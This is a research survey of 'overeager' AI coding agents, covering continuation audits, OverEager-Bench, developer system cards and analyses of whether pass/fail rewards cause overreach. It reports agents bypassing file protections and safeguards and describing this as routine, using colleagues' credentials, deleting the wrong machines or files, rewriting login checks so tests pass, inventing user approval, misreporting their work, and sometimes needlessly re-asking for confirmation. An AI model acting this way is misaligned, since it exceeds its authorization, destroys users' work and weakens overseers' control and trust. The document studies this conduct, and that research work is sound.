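*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of several models. Safety tests often use invented scenarios, which capable models can recognize and then behave differently. Lim and Neo instead start from real sessions in SWE-Chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents. A language model cuts a session at a suitable point. A second model, the auditor, then writes the user's next messages and the simulated results of the agent's commands. The agent under test continues the session for up to three exchanges. A judge reads everything but scores only what happens after the cut.

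The study used 100 sessions from 41 projects and steered each one toward three situations. It tested three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, a lower-cost OpenAI model; DeepSeek V4 Pro; and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This gave 900 audits.

| Situation | What the judge counted | Range across the three models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file the agent needs to edit is write-protected | Lifting the protection or getting around it | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
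| The user's login fails, and a colleague's is stored nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user only asks "how" and "why" questions | Creating, editing or deleting files | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |

With 100 audits per model in each situation, the models clearly differ only in their results for questions. The differences in the other two rows could be due to chance.

The continuations were fairly convincing. When another judge compared them with real sessions, it picked the continuation as the real one 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43% on the same comparison, and scenarios that an auditor invented from scratch scored 29%. The comparison covered only ten of the sessions. In five of the 900 audits, the agent hinted in its text that it might be in a test.

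Overreach can be frequent without being serious. A separate judge rated each audit from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and how much harm could result. Nearly every agent overreached in the write-protected situation, but each model's average rating there was below 1.8.

### Getting past an obstacle

In a training sandbox, a permission error is usually a fault in the setup, since nobody else uses the machine. If the task requires the blocked step, an agent that clears the error can go on to pass, while one that stops to report it gets 0. Clearing obstacles should therefore be more common in passing attempts at such tasks than in failing ones.

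The agents in the audits behaved as this account predicts. Lim and Neo report that the agents treated the error as something to repair and often tried another method when the first one failed. Kimi K3 tried six methods in one run. In another run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection, removed it, and never restored it. It described each step as routine maintenance, so a user skimming the log could easily have missed that it had removed a safeguard.

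OpenAI found similar behavior when it tested how agents respond to restrictions such as access errors. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without safeguards that would stop many such actions in a real product.

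These rates apply only when an agent meets an obstacle. Anthropic monitored most of its internal use of Claude Mythos 5 and found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Most completions presumably involve no restriction to circumvent, so the rate could still be high among those that do.

One rival explanation is that the agents misread the situation. Write protection on a file in a user's own project could easily be accidental, and many programmers would unlock the file. Lim and Neo tested this by repeating the 100 audits with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

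For the first two models, then, the overreach depended on the absence of an explicit prohibition, and other tests show the same pattern. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude Code's rate of overeager behavior rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed the sentence stating the authorized scope from their prompts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

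These results fit both the misreading explanation and the pass/fail account. If a grader ignores scope, the agent never loses reward for assuming that anything not forbidden is allowed. Training could therefore teach this assumption, or at least leave it uncorrected. The models could also have learned it from text written by programmers, who clear permission errors all the time. The audits can't separate these possibilities, because they tested only finished models.

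Misreading the rule can't explain all of Kimi K3's 13 cases. In one, the agent called the rule a hard constraint, then reasoned that it needed to work around the rule. In another, it tried to unlock the file as soon as the edit failed, then reread the rule and put the change in a different file. In the second case, the agent seems to have acted out of habit before considering the rule.

Anthropic has reported a more serious case, in which a model took offensive actions on the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic judged that its actions were consistent with knowing otherwise. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic also found that the models in these incidents never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise, so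 the behavior resembles overreach more than the pursuit of a separate goal. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

### Using access that happens to be available

A password or access token in a training sandbox has no real owner who could object. If using it lets the agent continue a stalled task, the attempt may pass. The selection pressure depends on how often training tasks contain usable credentials that the agent wasn't meant to use, and developers haven't disclosed this.

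The rates in the audits, between 1% and 6%, are low partly because in some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, as Lim and Neo found. The rate among agents that found the login must be higher, but Lim and Neo don't report it.

In the most serious case, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching accounts might be risky, then switched and opened a pull request in the colleague's name. The simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the request or the user should. The agent recognized that closing it would mean using the colleague's account again, and closed it without asking first.

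Developers have seen similar behavior internally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep an object-tracking job running. When the job could not read its files, the model searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. In a later simulation, GPT-6 Astra was supposed to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. OpenAI reports that the model extracted the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

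In both cases the access served the user's goal, as the mechanism predicts. But an agent might also use a credential because it doesn't understand whose it is. Lim and Neo say that agents often acknowledged that the login belonged to another account, but may not have understood that this meant another person. A user with several accounts might well want the agent to try them all. This explanation is weaker for the DeepSeek run, at least after the user explained the problem.

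### Acting on a guess instead of asking

When nobody can answer an agent's questions during training, the training favors guessing over asking. A wrong guess in training leads to nothing worse than a failed attempt, but on a user's machine it can destroy somebody's work.

In an example from OpenAI, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of those machines might have been lost.

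Anthropic reports similar behavior during training. It used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos 5. In some, the model silently reinterpreted tasks that it thought contained typos, or invented missing inputs instead of pointing out the problem. In others, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. The reward could therefore have reinforced or discouraged these habits, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they were more common in passing attempts than in failing ones.

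Agents sometimes act as though they had permission that nobody gave. In one case from Anthropic's monitoring, Claude Mythos 5 invented a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. The small shop agent that Bao and colleagues trained also went ahead without the customer's "yes", although it didn't make up a reply.

OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, Astra had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. An agent trained with automatic replies like those in OpenHands' former test setup could learn to treat any reply as permission, but nothing published shows that Astra was trained this way.

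The product around the model may also cause overreach. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, agents in products that let them proceed freely, such as Claude Code and Codex, took unrequested actions substantially more often than agents in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

Instructions also affect how often a model acts without authorization. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks designed to provoke mistakes through ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. OpenAI reports that the rate was 7.4% with the policy users get by default. The model's training was the same in both conditions, so a high rate of acting without asking isn't enough by itself to establish what the training rewarded.

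Some destructive actions are accidents rather than guesses about the user's wishes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to their computers. It accidentally wiped the user's home directory while trying to change the location of a temporary folder. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake". A reward that ignores side effects gives an agent little reason to guard against such errors, but the errors don't help it pass the grader.

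### Treating a question as a request for a change

In a repair task graded by tests, an agent that explains the bug perfectly but submits no patch scores 0. Many training tasks come from problem reports, some of which are probably phrased as questions, such as why a function is so slow. An agent could learn from these tasks that the right response to a question about code is to edit it. This is consistent with the finding that test-only training made models alter more programs that were already correct.

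In the audits where users asked only questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one audit, the user asked why Kimi K3 had let an error pass silently instead of stopping the run, and whether this would create a duplicate task. The agent agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, adding a change the user had never mentioned.

The count for questions is less reliable than the other two. Lim and Neo had a person check ten audits from each situation without seeing the judge's verdicts. For the write-protected file and the colleague's login, the person agreed with the judge in every case the person could decide, but for questions they agreed in only seven of ten. Cohen's kappa for questions, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.44. The judge's estimated precision was 0.55, so the person would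 have confirmed only about 29 of the 52 audits it flagged across the three models, though an estimate based on ten audits is very rough.

In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't consider a real change. The judge had been told to count any edit, so its verdicts were correct under its instructions. These cases fit the causal explanation less well, because rewriting a comment can't make a failing test pass.

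A more ordinary explanation is that people often phrase polite requests as questions. Lim and Neo selected sessions in which the agent had written all the code, so these users were accustomed to having it make changes. From them, a question about why something is slow may well be a request to fix it. In one audit, Kimi K3 explicitly considered this possibility, decided that the user wanted an explanation and possibly an implementation, and edited the file.

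The three situations rank roughly as one would expect from pass/fail training, since permission errors are probably common in sandboxes and other people's logins are probably rare. But a model that had simply learned what programmers tend to accept could produce the same order. Many programmers would unlock a file in their own project, and few would open a pull request in a colleague's name.

### What developers measured and what they suspect

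Some developers have named a cause for their models' overreach. These statements carry some weight because the developers know how they trained the models, but none comes with an experiment that isolates the cause.

| Model | What the developer reports | What it says about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More severe misaligned actions than GPT-5.5 in simulated internal use | Suspects greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts |
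| Claude Mythos 5 | More destructive actions and scope creep than Claude Opus 4.8 in resumed sessions | Names no specific cause |
| Kimi K3 | A tendency to make unexpected decisions for the user, with no rate | Attributes it to training on long, difficult tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fewer severe misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated internal use | Says training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, but doesn't isolate the effect |

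OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by having each model continue partly finished sessions from its own staff's work, while another model simulated the results of commands. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

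OpenAI says it suspects that the increase comes from the model being more persistent. It has also observed that system prompts emphasizing persistence can make the problem worse, but it gives no numbers. Even if persistence is the cause, OpenAI doesn't say what made the model more persistent. Two obvious candidates are a reward for finishing difficult tasks and more time to reason, which gives an agent more chances to find a way around an obstacle.

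Moonshot AI's explanation is closer to the mechanism. In its list of limitations, *Kimi K3* (2026) says that training emphasized long, challenging tasks and that "as a result" the model may make unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or unclear requests. It states this link as fact but gives no supporting measurement, such as a comparison with a version trained on shorter tasks.

A simple calculation shows why the link is plausible. Suppose an agent stops to report each obstacle with probability s, and stopping ends the attempt. If a task has k obstacles, the agent reaches the end with probability

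(1 − s)^k

An agent that stops at each obstacle with probability s = 0.1 finishes 90% of tasks with one obstacle but only 12% of those with 20. An agent that never stops finishes all of them. If every finished task passes, never stopping raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points on the short tasks and by 88 on the long ones. Training on long tasks would then select much more strongly against stopping. The calculation assumes that the agent can get past every obstacle without spoiling the result, which real tasks won't always allow.

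The design of the audits may also explain some of Kimi K3's results. In its list of limitations, Moonshot AI warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if it takes over a session that another model started, and every session in the audits had begun with Claude Code. The other two models also had to continue Claude's work, but Moonshot's warning suggests that Kimi K3 may be unusually sensitive to this. Some of the 31 edits in reply to questions, and some of the 13 violations of the written rule, could therefore be due to the switch between models. Repeating the audits on sessions that Kimi K3 had started would test this.

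Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's analysis of internal activity indicates that the model is aware of transgressing at the time, so these cases are less likely to be honest mistakes.

To compare models, Anthropic collected internal sessions in which a Claude model had acted destructively without proper authorization, cut each one just before the destructive act, and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively, bypassed safeguards and exceeded the request more often than Claude Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects. Anthropic flagged destructive behavior in only 1–2% of these sessions, even though it had chosen them because they had gone wrong before.

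In discussing this comparison, Anthropic doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did worse. The card includes a review by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had given access to internal discussions. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions as likely consequences of decisions that improved Mythos 5 in other ways. The review doesn't identify the regressions or the decisions, so we can't tell from it whether rewards for passing were responsible.

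The newer results for GPT-6 Astra show that overreach doesn't have to increase as models become more capable. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 internal tasks, and reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol. In the test with access errors and similar restrictions, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard cybersecurity problems with a tempting target planted outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training, but that it built no training tasks specifically for this test. If those penalties caused the improvement, their effect carried over to an unfamiliar situation, as a developer would want from a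 reward that covers scope. But the two models differ in many other ways, and no published comparison removes only the penalties.

Astra's reasoning also suggested awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated internal tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't account for the difference, though unexpressed awareness could still contribute.

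Most of Astra's remaining severe cases resemble overreach that helps finish a task. In one, the user wanted an urgent change deployed from an unreviewed branch, and Astra altered the safeguard that prevented this. In another, Astra set up an assistant to run every hour and fix failing tests, gave it every available permission on the connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though most other kinds of misbehavior declined.

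## Overreach that the mechanism does not explain

Agents also take unrequested actions that would probably not have helped them pass in training. By the Price equation, a pass/fail reward shouldn't make such habits much more common, so something else must have caused them. These habits are often hard to identify, because one that looks useless in deployment may have helped agents pass some training tasks.

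### Extra code that wins no passes

Zhu and colleagues trained their own small models and also measured over-editing in leading ones. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions with known solutions, then asked the leading models to fix the bugs. Half of the tasks require changing a single token, and none requires changing more than two lines. The researchers scored passing repairs by excess edit distance, which they also used in their training reward.

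In one task, a one-line change passes all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to resample a curve. Among the models that passed this task in all five tries, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

The researchers then added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning mode, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, with gains in 40 combinations. If the extra code had been helping models pass, the rate should have fallen.

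Comparing models gives a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning repaired 91.8% of the functions with an average excess of 0.070, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort repaired 71.3% with an average excess of 0.438.

To see what the extra code did, Zhu and colleagues collected 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 from five models. GPT-5.5 sorted these repairs into categories, and each could belong to more than one.

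| Unnecessary change | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Rewriting how the function processes its data | 63.2% |
| Changing outputs, side effects or which data the function modifies | 34.7% |
| Extra features, such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% |

A person audited 100 repairs with high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Some of the unnecessary edits could do damage. In one repair, GPT-5.5 made a program that records processor use write a single JSON array instead of one record per line. The tests passed, but another program that reads the file line by line could stop working.

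Zhu and colleagues think the models act as if the user had asked for robust code. Both versions of the request said "Fix and complete my function", which may have encouraged this, since a model could take "complete" as an invitation to add things.

The survey doesn't rule out the pass/fail reward as a cause. Hidden tests in training often check cases that the description leaves out, so an agent that handles empty inputs and missing values may pass more often. It could then keep adding such checks on tasks where they achieve nothing. This explanation is less plausible for plots and reports. The clause may also have raised the pass rate by making models read the existing code more carefully, but the Price equation depends on how passing and failing attempts differ under the same request.

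### Deleting more than the rubbish

The deleted credentials file, .env.old, comes from OverEager-Bench, the benchmark that Qu and colleagues built around their definition of overeager actions. It has 500 scenarios, and they did about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. Every scenario has a harmless request that the agent can complete without overstepping, and traps such as a file that looks disposable but isn't. The researchers accepted a scenario only if a scripted overeager agent would set off more traps than a cautious one. They used fixed rules to check the record of each run.

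Deleting the only copy of some credentials doesn't make a failing test pass. Pass/fail training could still encourage it if it included cleanup tasks whose graders checked only that the unwanted files were gone. An agent that deleted everything would always pass such a task, while a careful one would sometimes leave a file it should have removed and fail. Developers don't appear to have published how common these tasks are.

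Other scenarios tempt agents to overreach in ways that do help them complete the task. In one run, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fix a test that failed with an "unauthorized" error, and the model rewrote the login check to let everyone through. In another, GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found a database password in the user's command history and used it to deploy a service.

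The table gives rates for three kinds of overreach. The rates come from a repeat of the benchmark that covers 11 of the 15 combinations of product and model. The Claude Code column appears to cover only GLM-4.6. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are command-line agents from OpenAI and Google.

| Kind of overreach | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a safety check | 36.7% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 35.3% |
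| Collecting credentials | 26.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Deleting too much in a cleanup | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |

If rewards for finishing tasks were the main cause, the first two kinds should be more common than the third. They are in Claude Code and Codex CLI, but not in OpenHands or Gemini CLI. This is a weak test because each kind has only 25 to 30 scenarios, some scenarios may be more tempting than others, and the columns cover different models.

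### The same model in different products

The product around a model made a large difference in OverEager-Bench. The table gives the share of runs with an overeager action for the three models that ran in all four products, and the share of tasks completed in each product.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
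| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the same training in every row, so training alone can't explain why its overreach rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. Overreach also didn't seem to help agents finish, since OpenHands had the least overreach and the highest completion rate.

The cause of the difference between products is less clear. Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues, but they turned off interactive confirmation for the tests, including in OpenHands. The difference could instead come from the standing instructions or the design of the tools. The researchers also needed separate software to read each product's log, and that software might have missed more in some products than in others.

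Sonnet 4.6 overreached about twice as often as the other two models in Claude Code, but not in the other products. This may be because Anthropic trains its models in software resembling Claude Code, so habits from training are most likely to show up there, but this is a guess. Most of Sonnet's overreach in Claude Code was fairly mild. It set off 14 traps of the highest severity, compared with 39 for GLM-4.6.

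The rates are probably somewhat too high. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. All six disagreements involved one kind of scenario, which was among those the rules flagged most often.

### Stating the limits of a task

Qu and colleagues ran GLM-4.6 in Claude Code on 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they included a statement of scope. Removing the statement raised the rate of overreach from 0% to 17.1%. It also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. This suggests that the models often overreached because they failed to infer an unstated limit, and that they could respect the limit once they knew it.

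However, the effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, which also varies the wording, the files and the traps. There, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios without a statement of scope and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. The smaller experiment was also unstable. Without a statement of scope, MiniMax-M2.7's overreach rate was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

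The 11.8% figure shows that agents overreach even when the limits are explicit. In one such scenario, GLM-4.6 in OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete" and another that the company needed for compliance. Failure to infer unstated limits can't be the cause there, and it wouldn't explain why Kimi K3 sometimes broke the written rule in the continuation audits.

### Agents that keep refactoring clean code

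An agent may also make unnecessary changes because the user keeps asking for changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask for more refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) ten times in a row. The user never said what to change or why. Five models worked on 50 short, clean algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects, all in Java.

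The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Measures such as complexity and technical debt improved sharply after the first turn and then leveled off, but the agents kept editing. On the short programs, they changed lines totaling 8 to 31 times the length of the original program before they first declined to edit. On the much longer student projects, the total was 0.5 to 0.9 times the original length.

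Most of these edits aren't overreach as defined here, because the user asked for them. Jiang and colleagues attribute them to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user even when it shouldn't, which earlier research has linked to training on human preferences. Claude Opus 4.8's behavior on the short programs fits this explanation. On average it first declined to edit around turn 3, earlier than any other model, but it resumed when the user kept asking, and its later changes amounted to 6.7 times the original code. A habit of editing widely would not explain why it stopped and then started again.

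The study also reports that agents edited code while claiming that no change was needed. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of the turns that contained such a claim. This figure needs caution because the researchers identified the claims with a keyword search. When they checked the search, they counted a flagged turn as a false alarm if the agent had edited the code, and 28% of flagged turns were false alarms. The main result counts those same turns as contradictions. In some of them, the agent may have called one part of the code clean while improving another.

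Pass/fail training could contribute here too, because repair tasks never reward leaving the code unchanged. The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of that training from sycophancy. The simulated user was also a deliberate worst case, since few people would ask for the same thing ten times without giving a reason.

### A preference for thorough-looking work

Developers also train models on human preferences. They show people pairs of answers, train a preference model to predict which one they choose, and use its scores as a reward. If people prefer work that looks thorough, this could teach agents to add checks, reports and features that nobody requested.

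People's preference for length seems too weak to explain much by itself. In the data *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the answers people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. But a preference model can exaggerate what it learns. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared preference models' choices with people's.

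Models favored the longer version in 60.1% of cases and the more structured one in 89.5%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a preference model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The models may have picked up these tendencies from imbalances in their training data. For example, when only one of two answers in that data used a list format, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

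These experiments used written answers to questions, so they show only that preference training could have such an effect on code. Programmers' tastes in code may also be less uniform. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare working solutions that differed in qualities such as comments or structure. The experts' ratings were more balanced than those of most language models, which tended toward the extremes.

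Preference training may plausibly explain the extra validation and plots in the survey by Zhu and colleagues. It doesn't explain deleting a backup well, because that doesn't make the agent's work look more thorough to someone reading its answer. If preference training is the cause, the overreach still comes from a faulty reward, though not a pass/fail one.

### Habits from older training

Models may overreach because they imitate the code and advice they read in pre-training, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict large amounts of text. Published code contains many input checks, and programmers routinely clear out old files. Older models also over-edit. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had an average excess of 0.278, compared with 0.070 for Claude Opus 4.7. If reinforcement learning on tests were the main cause, and developers have been doing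 more of it, excess edits should have increased between these two models.

But this is indirect evidence. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, and may have trained the newer one specifically to make smaller edits. Test results may also have influenced the older model's training.

### What developers complain about

Benchmarks can't show how often overreach occurs in ordinary work, because their designers choose the situations that tempt agents to overreach. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. It used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer said or meant and the developer objected. The table shows what went wrong, separately for agents in code editors and agents in terminals. An episode can appear in more than one row.

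| What the agent did | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the stated scope | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

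The row for going beyond the stated scope is closest to overreach, with about 1,640 episodes, or roughly 8 per 100 sessions. In one recurring pattern, agents treat a question as permission to change code. In another, they treat a narrow task as a reason to add infrastructure that nobody requested. In one episode, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the document's proportions, although the developer had wanted landscape throughout. Pass/fail training might explain the first pattern better than the second, but Tang and colleagues don't report how many episodes belong to each.

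In 39% of the episodes in this row, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted, so guessing wrongly about intent seems to be a common cause. But it can't explain most of the broken constraints, because the developers had stated those. Some of the broken constraints are also overreach, such as when an agent turned a minimal database change into a full migration. Others are excessive caution, such as when an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to.

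The count leaves out overreach that nobody complained about. Before settling on the 16,118 episodes, Tang and colleagues discarded about 2,060 candidates in which the agent did something unrequested but the developer showed no dissatisfaction. They kept fewer scope episodes than that. Developers may have welcomed many of the actions in the discarded candidates, but they could also have missed some or undone them without complaining.

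In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. The model that labeled the episodes classified 8.5% of them as involving system damage, and just 11 as involving damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do. In one, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. All the sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, so the rates may differ in private company projects.

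### Habits that a grader leaves uncorrected

The best defense of the pass/fail explanation is that a habit can persist because of the grader even if the grader didn't create it. Suppose an agent deletes old backups in 20% of its attempts when reinforcement learning begins, and deleting them has no effect on passing. With a pass/fail reward, the rate stays near 20%. If the grader instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each attempt that included a deletion, the odds of deletion would fall by about 5% per update at a step size of 0.1. After 100 updates, the agent would delete backups in fewer than 0.2% of its attempts.

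This argument holds whether the habit came from pre-training, human preferences or imitation. It also fits the Qwen models that Zhan and colleagues trained, which over-edited before test-only training and continued to do so afterward.

Tang and colleagues offer a related explanation, suggesting that rewards may favor correct code because it is easier to measure than following a developer's constraints or reporting honestly. In their data, developers objected less often overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. This trend only partly supports their explanation, because the share of episodes in which agents went beyond the stated scope also fell, although ordinary tests don't measure that either. And because objections became less common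 overall, the growing share doesn't mean that agents broke constraints more often.

The defense applies only to habits that appear in training attempts. It also doesn't apply to the pass/fail grader alone, since preference training and training on written principles could have removed the same habits and evidently didn't. A habit left uncorrected in the model can't by itself explain why Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands.
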